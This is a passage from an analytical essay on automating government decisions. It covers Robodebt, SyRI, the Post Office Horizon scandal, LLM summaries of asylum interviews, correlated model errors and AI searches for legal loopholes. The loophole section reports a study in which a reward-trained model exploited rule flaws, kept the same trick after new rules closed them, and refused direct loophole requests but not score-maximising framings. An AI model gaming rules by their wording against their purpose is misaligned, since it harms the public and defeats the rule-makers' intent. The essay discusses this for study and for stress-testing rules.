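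The other cases fit this account. Families in Jharkhand were better off where the machine ran offline, because no dealer had to take responsibility for an exception. Chinese judges have to explain themselves only when they depart from similar cases. Officials and dealers exploited the systems where they stood to gain and their victims, the depositors and ration customers, had little power over them. None of this depends on how much discretion a country's officials have overall. Australian compliance officers, who work in a rule-bound state, would have faced similar odds if they had tried to cancel a Robodebt demand.

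These cases probably make officials look worse than they are. An official in Telangana who visited a family, saw that it had no car and approved the card would not have made the news. The state could find out how often that happened, because its officials had to record their reasons whenever they went against the software.

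## Are rule-bound states better at finding and undoing the damage?

In Telangana, officials had to write down their reasons for overruling the software. The main argument against the claim that rule-bound states are more exposed to AI failures is that written reasons and rules should help these states find failures sooner and undo more of the harm.

### What a written rule gives to the people who check

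A precise statute makes a wrong decision easier to prove because people can work out what the right one would have been. Under Australia's benefits law, a claimant with her payslips could show that her Robodebt demand was false, and a lawyer could show that the method was unlawful for everyone. Where the law permits several outcomes, a court usually asks only whether the official's choice was reasonable.

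Written rules also help people with no stake in a particular case find errors. An auditor can recalculate a sample of files under the statute. If a journalist finds that a program counted one pensioner's heating grant as income, she can ask whether it treats everyone that way, and the answer covers every pensioner in the country. Finding that a caseworker turned a man away for being rude would not tell her how other applicants were treated.

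An agency that discovers a uniform error can also reverse it in one batch. It corrects the program, runs the old cases again and pays the difference, even to people who never complained. If the errors are scattered, staff have to reopen the files one at a time without knowing which ones are wrong. Correcting cases in a batch depends on good records, which New Zealand's ministry lacked when it had to count the people affected by hand.

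### How long can a uniform error last before it does more harm?

Suppose an agency has 100,000 cases and its officials, working separately, get 5,000 of them wrong. Appeals correct 10% of these errors immediately. The other 4,500 each last 24 months, until the next full review of the file. That adds up to 4,500 × 24 = 108,000 wrong case-months, each of which is one person living with a wrong decision for one month.

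A second agency uses one program, which has a 5% chance of getting all 100,000 cases wrong. The expected harm is 0.05 × 100,000, or 5,000 wrong case-months, for every month the error goes undetected. The two agencies do the same expected harm if detection takes 108,000 ÷ 5,000, or 21.6 months. If detection takes one month, the second agency does less than a twentieth of the first's expected harm. If it takes 52 months, as long as Robodebt lasted, the second agency does 2.4 times as much.

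The caseload and the error rate cancel out if the error rate is the same at both agencies. The break-even time is then the share of scattered errors that appeals miss, multiplied by how long those errors last, which here is 0.9 × 24 = 21.6 months. If appeals caught half of the errors, the break-even time would fall to 12 months. If careful testing cut the program's chance of failure to 1%, the break-even time would rise to nine years. The answer depends heavily on how long an ordinary caseworker's mistake lasts, which agencies rarely measure.

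The sum leaves out the load on appeal offices. If one in ten people with a wrong decision appeals, the officials' errors produce 500 appeals and the program's failure produces 10,000. An office that can settle 500 a month would need 20 months to settle the 10,000, and unrelated appeals would be delayed too. But 10,000 similar appeals are hard to overlook, and an agency that recognises the pattern can settle them all by rerunning the program. Agencies can be slow to recognise it, though, as happened with New Zealand's lost winter payments.

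An error can also do more harm to each person when it affects many people at once. A family that loses its benefit can borrow from a neighbour, but not if the whole street loses it on the same morning. If a mass failure did twice as much harm per person, the break-even time would halve to 10.8 months. Scattered errors can do more harm per person if they last longer, though. Many households can get through one late payment, but someone who goes without a benefit for two years may lose their home, and in the example the scattered errors that appeals miss all last two years.

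### Four days for an exam algorithm

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have got and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to adjust the estimates, largely to fit each school's past results, so a strong student could lose a grade just because their school's past results were weak. A-level results, which universities use to confirm places, came out on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered around 39% of the teachers' grades, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*.

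At first the UK government told students to appeal. Ofqual published guidance on appeals but quickly withdrew it on 15 August. Two days later the government abandoned the algorithm. In *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, the government conceded that the system had produced too many inconsistent and unfair results. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) announced that every student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. He also acknowledged that asking schools to appeal against wrong grades had burdened teachers who needed to prepare for the new term.

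One decision replaced a very large number of appeals. But the government could make it only because teachers had already supplied their own grade for every student. An agency that has stopped asking its caseworkers for their opinion has nothing similar to fall back on. Ofqual told MPs that the correction would also affect the next year's students, who would have to compete for the same opportunities with people who had the higher grades. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had introduced similar models and withdrew them too.

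### A court strikes down SyRI

The Dutch government's SyRI system (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or System Risk Indication) combined data from government databases to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It had been in use since 2014, according to Human Rights Pulse's *Dutch court finds SyRI algorithm violates human rights norms in landmark case*. Several civil society groups and two private individuals sued the state, and a trade union confederation joined them.

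The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) summarises the ruling of 5 February 2020 on a law meant to prevent fraud. The European Convention requires a fair balance between that public interest and respect for private life. The state argued that the law contained enough safeguards. The court disagreed, found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the law had no binding effect.

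The judges could strike down the SyRI law without finding that the system had wrongly accused anybody. Because the government had put its powers into a statute, the claimants had a text to challenge and the judges could test it against a higher law. If officials had swapped lists of suspects informally, a lawsuit would have been much harder to bring. But the secrecy that made the law invalid also made individual errors hard to undo. The government kept the risk model secret and had no general duty to tell people it had processed their data, so someone SyRI had wrongly flagged might never find out.

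### Correction times compared

In the table, a correction is the moment when someone stopped or substantially changed the faulty procedure. People often waited much longer for their money.

| System | First affected people | What changed it | Time to correction | What remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam algorithm | 13 August 2020 | The government dropped it after public pressure | 4 days | Next year's students competed with inflated grades |
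| UK Child Benefit travel checks | August 2025 | HMRC changed the procedure after complaints | 2–4 weeks after problems emerged, 2–3 months after the first suspensions | 628 cases undecided in April 2026 |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | The government conceded a court case | 4 years 4 months | Court approved the second settlement in June 2026 |
| SyRI | 2014 | A court struck down the law | 5–6 years | Nobody knows how many people it wrongly flagged |
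| Dutch childcare allowance | Around 2009 | The highest administrative court changed its reading of the law | About 10 years | Many parents still waiting for assessments in early 2025 |

The Child Benefit figure of two to four weeks, from the National Audit Office, is the time HMRC took to change its procedure after problems began to emerge in mid-October 2025. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long the average family waited to get its payments back. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each.

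All five cases come from rule-bound states with independent courts and a free press, so these features can't explain why one correction took four days and another took ten years. In both quick corrections, many people discovered the problem within a short time and were sure they had done nothing wrong. A mother in Leeds, for example, knows that she hasn't emigrated. Robodebt letters and Dutch repayment demands went out over years, and recipients had to consider whether they had made a mistake themselves.

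Admitting the error also cost some governments more than others. Raising the exam grades cost the government little, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up the promised savings and repaying hundreds of millions of dollars. The Australian and Dutch agencies also had a legal position to defend, and they defended it separately in each claimant's case.

Errors that officials make by hand can last just as long. Norway misread European law for 25 years, and American asylum judges were still deciding cases very differently from one another in 2024. No agency could reverse the judges' decisions in bulk, because each was lawful on its own and nobody knows which of two disagreeing judges was right.

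### Horizon and the computer that courts trusted

The strongest evidence against the opposing argument is the British Post Office scandal, in which the courts helped keep an error going. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu. Most of its branches were run by self-employed subpostmasters, whose contracts made them responsible for missing money. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it was not.

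Suppose Horizon showed a shortfall of £3,000 that a subpostmaster couldn't explain. She could pay it out of her savings, or she could confirm accounts she believed were wrong so that the branch could open the next day, and risk a charge of false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on computer evidence, according to the Law Gazette. Horizon's figures influenced decisions about whom to pursue, though the system didn't decide anyone's case.

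The error came from one system but struck only some branches, so it didn't look uniform from the outside. Helpline staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare the cases.

A change in the law of evidence made things worse. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer document in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Post Office wanted this changed. According to the Law Gazette, it told the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, that it might need its computerised accounts to prosecute subpostmasters, and that such cases could fail on technical requirements. In 1997, the commission recommended repealing the rule.

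Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the burden shifts to whoever relies on it (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). To show that, a subpostmaster needed records of Horizon's faults, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held them. In the House of Lords in February 2026, the justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that the presumption can be an "enormous obstacle for defendants" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

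The presumption also made the courts' checks less independent of one another. If 900 defendants come before judges who all start by assuming that Horizon works, the 900 trials test Horizon much less than they appear to. Dutch parents had the same problem when every judge followed one harsh precedent.

How much the presumption contributed is open to dispute. The UK government attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and maintains that no change to the presumption can protect against a party that misleads the court. The old rule was also fairly easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly. A Post Office employee might have vouched for Horizon in the same way. Still, requiring prosecutors to prove that software works gives the defence an opportunity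 to ask about its faults.

Horizon fits the claim about rule-bound states only in part, because Parliament had repealed a written safeguard and left a judge-made assumption in its place. Other countries' written rules are stricter. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigns for the subpostmasters, described a minister's letter about those rules in the March debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). According to the letter, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. Arbuthnot added that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

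### Undoing Horizon

In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's faults could have caused the shortfalls. The correction had taken 20 years by the table's measure, and most of the convictions still stood. A television drama about the scandal aired in January 2024. It revealed nothing new, according to Computer Weekly, but the government then acted quickly, and in May Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions with a single act.

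Defenders of rule-bound states have this kind of batch correction in mind, but like any general rule, it left some cases out. It did not cover people whom the benefits department had prosecuted, who number about 100 according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). It also did not cover people convicted because of Capture, faulty accounting software that some branches had used before Horizon. In the March debate, Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, complained that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal after spending more than £100 million of public money to defend Horizon (speech text on Parallel Parliament).

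Financial redress has been large but slow. By the end of July 2026, more than 13,300 people had received a total of about £1,666 million, an average of roughly £125,000 each (UK government, *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026). The biggest scheme, for people who had covered apparent shortfalls, had received 14,086 claims by May, and 1,666 claimants were still waiting for an offer (UK government, *Post Office financial redress data as of 22 May 2026*, 2026). In June, Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported that a parliamentary committee had urged ministers to clear the remaining claims by the end of the year. The scheme for Capture opened only in October 2025 and had paid a little over £8.5 million by the end of July (UK government, *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026*, 2026).

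Rules designed to make compensation fair can delay it. The Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026) criticises the claims process for Horizon and other public scandals as complex and legalistic. Of the claimants who answered the committee's survey, 76% found the process distressing or retraumatising. The committee wants an independent body to run all such schemes, so that victims no longer have to claim from the organisation that harmed them.

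Reform of the presumption has moved even more slowly. The government asked for evidence on it in early 2025 and suggested limiting any change to evidence that software generates, such as accounts, automated fraud alerts and AI output. The change would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. This distinction is less clear than it seems, because a breathalyser also calculates its result. Levitt objected that the old rule, if restored in full, would cover everything from phone messages to medical records and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill.

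Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing the presumption by statute. She withdrew the amendment in March 2026 because the government planned to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts conduct cases. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) had no item on computer evidence. Members agreed there that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also common law, so the rules may be able to require more disclosure about software but not abolish the presumption. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), signed the same day, changed neither the part on expert evidence nor the part on hearsay.

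### Failures that nobody has found

When Beamish first raised Capture, the Post Office had no information about it. Campaigners and former subpostmasters had to piece together how the software had worked. Without the publicity around Horizon, Capture's victims might never have learned that others had the same problem, and no list of software scandals would include it.

Countries that look harder find more failures, so counts of scandals are not directly comparable across countries. This selection problem also distorts correction times, which exist only for failures that someone has found.

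Suppose two states each have 100 failures that begin in the same month. In the first state, close scrutiny gives each failure a 10% chance of discovery every month, so failures last ten months on average. In the second, the chance is 1% and the average is 100 months. After ten years, the first state has found practically all of its failures. The second has found about 70, which lasted only 49 months on average because the slowest 30 are still undiscovered. The public record therefore shows fewer failures in the second state than in the first, and makes the second state seem to correct them in about half the time it really needs.

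The record is also biased against rule-bound states, because parliaments and courts mostly investigate errors that lasted for years. If the agency with the heating-grant error corrects every payment on Tuesday night, the case may get only a brief mention in the local paper. Nobody knows how many uniform errors agencies fix within a week, and the break-even sum depends heavily on that number.

Agencies' own statistics don't fill the gap, because, like HMRC's figures on Child Benefit, they concentrate on the errors that cost the state money.

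A fair comparison would need random samples of decisions from two offices that do the same work, one bound by detailed rules and one with wide discretion. Independent reviewers would recheck every sampled decision, whether or not anyone had complained, and record how long each error had lasted. This would be easier in the rule-bound office, because two reviewers could disagree about whether the same discretionary decision was an error.

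## Does the difference survive AI that can make judgment calls?

Until recently, an office that paid hardship grants "where the official considers it reasonable" had few explicit rules to program, so it kept its officials. A language model can now read a pensioner's letter about her broken boiler and answer whether a grant would be reasonable, without anyone having defined the word. Codified procedures are therefore no longer so clearly easier to automate. If discretionary offices also use language models for this work, they may lose the independent judgment that was supposed to protect them.

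### Artificial discretion

Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, introduced the term artificial discretion for AI that supports or automates officials' judgment. They sorted tasks by how much judgment they need. Issuing parking tickets needs little, so an agency can automate it. They thought AI should only advise on tasks with little structure, scarce data or goals that are hard to define, such as handling a domestic dispute, where a police officer has many possible responses.

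They expected machines to be cheaper than people at any task machines can do, because an extra case costs almost nothing. But they could not tell how much judgment a task must involve before people do it better, and advised agencies to be cautious. They also warned that governments are tempted into overambitious projects because AI is so easy to scale up.

Young and colleagues gave a second reason to automate a task, which is that the quality of decisions varies a lot between officials. This test can conflict with the one based on how much judgment the task needs. Asylum claims need a great deal of judgment, which suggests that AI should only advise. But American immigration judges decide similar claims very differently, which is a strong case for automation on the second test. The claim about rule-bound states relies on officials who judge independently, and their disagreements give a government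 a reason to replace them with AI.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office moved partly in this direction in 2024, when it tested two tools based on language models for asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. The other searches and summarises the department's information about applicants' home countries. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with a summary spent 23 minutes less reviewing the transcript than a comparison group, and the search tool saved 37 minutes a case. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tools.

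That result may not carry over to everyday use. Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% for mistakes or omissions, so the pilot couldn't show what caseworkers do with a bad one. In a survey that only 26 people answered, 23% were not fully confident even in the remaining summaries.

Caseworkers received the search tool in July 2025. The minister Norris (2026) announced in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the summarising tool had become operational on 27 April 2026 and that caseworkers still had to read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026) reply in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing for members of parliament, that nobody requires caseworkers to compare the summary with the transcript. The pilot version made this harder because its summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. Applicants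 are not told that the department uses the tools and can't see or correct the summary. Open Rights Group (2026), a digital rights campaign group, adds in *Automating the Hostile Environment* that the model may misinterpret people whose first language isn't English.

The later figures are worse than the pilot's. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so it may be counting faults that weren't counted in the pilot. The failure rate also doesn't show how many claims were wrongly decided, since a caseworker who reads the transcript can make up for a bad summary.

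A summary affects a decision differently from a score or a recommendation because it gives the caseworker no suggestion to accept or reject. EIN, a British immigration law website, quotes a legal opinion from March 2026 which stresses that both tools create new text instead of just organising the sources. Suppose a woman mentions on page 31 of her interview that the police came back for her brother, and the summary leaves this out. The caseworker may remember the passage from the transcript, but nothing prompts her to look for it.

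Officials also consult language models on their own initiative. In Colombia, the body that administers the courts surveyed 3,152 judicial employees and found that about one in three had used AI, most often ChatGPT. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey and describes the use as largely unsupervised. A state can therefore keep all its judges and still have many of them consulting the same company's models.

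### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Officials who consult different models may still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

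Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on almost every question that both got wrong. An agency that buys from several suppliers may therefore get less variety as their models improve.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to an official's judgment, and compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Such ratings are subjective, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the researchers.

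Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by three leading models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the earlier formula for the variance of a total, averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 gives about the same error variance as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from other questions, and a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

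Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the test. A few of the hardest questions depended on a document the models hadn't received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The models also couldn't search the internet, which an official's tool might allow.

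The weakest model in the same study scored only 57.7%, so the choice of supplier matters a lot. Models can also differ in how often they guess when they lack the answer. Suppose one model guesses, wrongly, on 60% of the questions it lacks the answer to, and another on 5%. If caseworkers put 1,000 such questions to each, the first would give 600 wrong answers and the second 50. The second model wouldn't necessarily be more accurate overall, since it might lack the answer to more questions. But a purchasing office that picks one of them for every caseworker makes a decision comparable to rewriting a national guideline.

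British departments don't all use the same AI supplier. Alsherif and Deen report that both asylum tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The government's public chatbot uses a model from Anthropic, according to a record published by DSIT, the science and technology ministry. Using different suppliers limits how many services one faulty model can affect, but it doesn't help an asylum applicant, whose interview still goes through a single tool.

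### The wording of the question

The answers also depend on how someone asks the question. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o did better on a contradiction in American tax law when the researchers pointed it out and had the model reason step by step. Without expert guidance, it struggled to find the problem.

If each official writes her own question, this sensitivity produces scattered differences, so two applicants with the same facts may get different answers. A single prompt from head office removes those differences, but a badly chosen phrase then affects every case. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt behind its summaries. Illingworth rebuilt it as best he could, sat the interview himself and ran the result a hundred times to show how the output varied. A circular to caseworkers would influence decisions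 in a similar way, but lawyers could get hold of it and challenge it in court.

### Can officials still refuse the advice?

The evidence on correlated errors supports the pessimistic inference that discretionary states lose their buffer because many officials consult the same few models. The optimistic inference is that officials remain free to reject the models' advice. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI shifts discretion within an agency rather than simply removing it. One of their examples is SALER, software that warns of possible irregularities in public purchasing in the Spanish region of Valencia. Civil servants treat a warning as a starting point and can override it. Goldsmith and Yang chose such cases to illustrate an argument, so they don't show how often officials override the software.

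How much of the buffer survives depends on how often officials follow the AI's advice. Suppose a thousand caseworkers ask the same model about a new kind of claim. The model has a 5% chance of getting this kind of claim wrong, and so does each caseworker who decides alone, independently of everyone else. Each caseworker follows the model with probability f. Two caseworkers' errors have a common cause only if both follow the model, which happens with probability f², so the correlation between their errors is f².

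| Chance that a caseworker follows the model | Correlation between two caseworkers' errors | Number of independent caseworkers who would give the same protection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 1.2 |

If caseworkers follow the same model 30% of the time, the office is about as well protected as one whose officials share training and circulars, for which the earlier example assumed a correlation of 0.1. At 90%, it resembles an office run by a single program. Using different models helps only a little. If the models' errors correlate at 0.77, as in the forecasting study, the errors of two caseworkers who each follow a different model 90% of the time would still correlate at 0.62.

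The calculation assumes that people follow bad advice as readily as good advice. Call staff in Allegheny County followed bad advice less readily, but they had heard the caller themselves. Automation bias is harder to resist for someone who reads the model's account first, and an official can't correct for a fact she doesn't know the model left out of its summary. The freedom to refuse advice therefore protects people mainly where officials see the evidence and form a view before they consult the model.

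Rule-bound offices can test a model more easily because they can check its answers against the statute, whereas nobody can calculate the correct answer to a claim for a "reasonable" hardship grant. But an agency can still run a model on the same hardship claim with the applicant's name changed or the paragraphs reordered, and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't work on an official who remembers the first file, so some arbitrary decisions may be easier to detect in a model than in an official, if someone runs the test.

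Some convergence would also be welcome, since immigration judges who moved towards the same model's advice would disagree less. But if the model is wrong about Colombia, it will be wrong in every courtroom that uses it.

### Can AI find the loopholes in published rules?

So far the mistakes have come from the state's own software, but published rules may carry a different risk, because anyone can have an AI search them for flaws. Suppose a benefit depends on a person's savings on the first day of the month. A chatbot could advise 100,000 applicants to give their money to a relative the day before, and software that checks only the balance would pay them all. This isn't strictly an AI system failure, since the chatbot does what its users want, but it adds to the harm from automated rules because no official is there to notice that thousands of people have just given away their savings.

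*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) studies an extreme version. In computing, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before anyone has fixed it. A legal zero-day is a previously unnoticed flaw in the law that causes serious disruption at once, without a court case, and takes weeks or months to repair. The paper's example is Australia's dual citizenship crisis. The constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901, but people realised only in 2017, without using AI, how this rule interacted with other countries' citizenship laws. The discovery forced out the deputy prime minister, threatened the government's majority and took about 18 months to resolve.

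To test whether AI could find such flaws, lawyers altered existing statutes. In one, they changed some definitions so that the wording still sounded natural but the act no longer covered conduct that should have been illegal. Each model received the original and the altered text and had to find the flaw and explain why it mattered. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time and the worst 1.85%. The uncertainty for the best model is large, at 13.5 percentage points either way.

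These scores are a weak guide to current risks. The models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones are much better at long chains of reasoning. The test also had only one accepted answer per statute, while a real legal system may contain many flaws. But the lawyers had shortened the statutes and planted the flaw, which made the flaw easier to find.

Another 2025 experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, came closer to a usable loophole. OpenAI's o1-preview produced what appeared to be a workable and entirely new way to reduce taxes, though no model did so consistently.

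Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rebuilt 32 real sets of rules, covering matters such as airline tickets and drug patents, without the amendments that later closed loopholes in them. They then trained a model with rewards for good results under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. Whenever it found one, the researchers added a rule against it. In the drug patent and credit card cases, the model's later strategies complied with the wording of the new rule but used the same trick.

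The model may have read about some of these loopholes, since they are well documented. In invented worlds with planted loopholes, the trained model still found 52% of them, but an untrained model asked many times found 61%. The institutions were simulated, so the study can't show how much money anyone would lose. Models often refused when researchers asked for loopholes directly, but almost never when asked to maximise a score.

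Such a search is less effective against vague standards, because an official can decide that a gift to a relative on the last day of the month wasn't genuine. But people can exploit vagueness as well. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used a language model to look for ambiguities in 20 Greek laws. The model flagged 312, and the most common type was vague wording such as "exceptional circumstances". The study counted the ambiguities the model flagged, not loopholes that anyone had used. Still, an applicant who knows which stories officials accept as exceptional can tell one, and a language model can write it well.

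Applicants can game a discretionary decision more easily if a language model makes it. Nobody can rehearse a hardship claim on the official who will read it. With a widely available model, an adviser could try a hundred versions of the letter and send the one that gets the best answer, much as Illingworth repeatedly ran his reconstruction of the asylum tool. A discretionary office that relies on one model would then be open to the same kind of search as a published rule, because its protection against gaming had come largely from the variety among its officials.

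Governments can run the same search for loopholes first. Sadler and Sherburn's models acted as reviewers checking a bill before it took effect, and Liu and colleagues propose stress-testing new rules in this way. Rule-bound states would gain most, since they have precise texts to test. But an amendment has to address the purpose of the loophole, or the next search will find a way around its wording.

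### Who answers for the decision?

When a caseworker follows a model's wrong advice, she can blame the model, her managers can blame her, and the supplier can point out that its tool only gives advice. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement like this an ethics sink, where responsibility is lost because people treat the AI as if it could bear some of it.

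Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI can't be held responsible as officials can. Bureaucracies hold people responsible through rewards and penalties, which work because officials care about their jobs, income and freedom. An operator can make software respond to a penalty, but can just as easily delete that response or the memory of the penalty. They think we don't need to know whether AI is conscious to settle this. They compare AI to the rules and files of Weber's bureaucracy, which extend what officials can do but aren't held responsible themselves.

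In their view, an ethics sink results from how people design the technology and the agency, so better design can avoid it. They set three conditions. A person must be accountable for every decision that AI affects, staff must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and the agency should use AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

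The second condition doesn't require anyone to understand how a model works. If software marks where two documents disagree, a clerk can check the documents. But to verify a summary of a 50-page interview, a caseworker has to compare it with the transcript, which uses up some of the 23 minutes the tool was meant to save. The condition is also harder to meet for a decision about "exceptional circumstances" than for a pension calculation, because the clerk has nothing definite to check the decision against.

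On stability, Schmitz and Bryson partly agree with people who want to keep officials' discretion. They draw on Zacka's argument that officials with different moral dispositions correct one another, and warn that widespread AI use could reduce this variety. Agencies would also need enough staff to get through a crisis and keep their knowledge of the work. A government that depends on one supplier's system could lose it if the company went bankrupt, or face blackmail. They acknowledge that AI could help a new government with harmful aims force its officials to conform. Even so, they reject calls to keep AI out of public administration, because they think well-designed systems could make agencies' decisions and records clearer.

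They hold that someone who answers for a decision needs room to decide and something to lose. The first condition is hard to meet when a tool shapes the decision before the official makes it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called people who have only something to lose "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The British asylum caseworker formally meets both conditions, but she didn't choose what the summary would leave out, and the people who wrote the prompt don't sign the refusal letter.

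## Can a state keep uniform rules without a single point of failure?

Uniform rules require an agency to give two people with the same facts the same answer, but not to calculate every answer with one program or introduce a new procedure for everyone at once. If an agency can give uniform answers without doing either, at a reasonable cost, much of the exposure in the earlier cases came from the way governments automated their rules.

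### Starting small

HMRC's second attempt to find Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad illustrates a staged rollout. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC capped new enquiries at 50 a week and made follow-up calls to claimants. If it had applied the same cap from August to mid-October 2025, it would have opened about 500 enquiries before the problems became clear. At the first rollout's error rate, roughly 300 eligible families would have lost payments, instead of 14,156.

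Three hundred families might not have complained loudly enough for anyone to notice, so the follow-up calls matter as much as the cap. A small stage also tends to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one case in a thousand, 500 cases have only a 39% chance of including at least one example. Other faults appear only at certain times of year. New Zealand began its mandatory reviews on 2 March, but the mistake about winter payments couldn't show until those payments started about two months later.

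The main drawback is delay. With a cap of 50 enquiries a week, HMRC would need about 47 years to make the roughly 123,000 enquiries behind its savings estimate, so it has to raise the cap long before it can rule out rare faults.

Some changes can't be introduced gradually. A new pension rate, for example, has to reach everyone on the date in the statute. But an agency can still compare each payment run with the previous one before it releases the money. If the software had to hold any run that reduced more than 2% of payments until a senior official approved it, it would have stopped the heating-grant error on Sunday night, because the update cut every payment. Uniform errors are unusually easy to catch this way. The limit would miss the Dutch tenant whose allowance fell to zero because of one wrong entry, and it would have been useless against Robodebt, whose managers wanted a large number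 of debts.

### Paying until a person has decided

If HMRC had given claimants a month's notice before suspending payments, it would have paid the 9,010 families it found ineligible in the first rollout for another four weeks. That would have cost about £1.3 million, compared with estimated savings of £60 million. This is a rough estimate from National Audit Office figures, which show that HMRC paid £13.3 billion to about 6.9 million families in 2024–25, or about £37 a week each.

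The month to reply protects people only if they can answer in time. In the first rollout, claimants who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions, while others received six pages. HMRC has since simplified its forms and lets people submit evidence online.

A fixed deadline also protects claimants less than a rule that payment continues until a person has decided the case. New Zealand's software suspended payments to people who had replied on time, because nobody had opened their replies. Under the second rule, they would have kept their payments and the ministry would have borne the expense of its backlog.

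Under that rule, a family that has moved abroad has an incentive to stay silent, so the agency needs staff who can decide what silence means, perhaps after a phone call and a check of payroll records. The rule also makes overpayments larger. Someone whom officials find ineligible after six months may owe six months of payments, and an honest person who misunderstood the rules may be unable to repay them. The agency must then either write off public money or create the kind of debt that ruined Dutch parents.

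### Two readings of one law

An agency can also have two teams separately turn the same statute into software, and pay automatically only when the two programs agree. If only one team gets a clause wrong, the results differ and a lawyer can review the clause before anyone loses money. This catches fewer mistakes the more the teams tend to make the same ones. Every claimant still gets one answer under one rule, because the second program is used only as a check.

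In 1986 the American computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested how independent such programs are by comparing 27 that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have, probably because everyone finds the same passages difficult. An error in the statute itself, like New Zealand's missing exemption for pensioners, would go into both programs.

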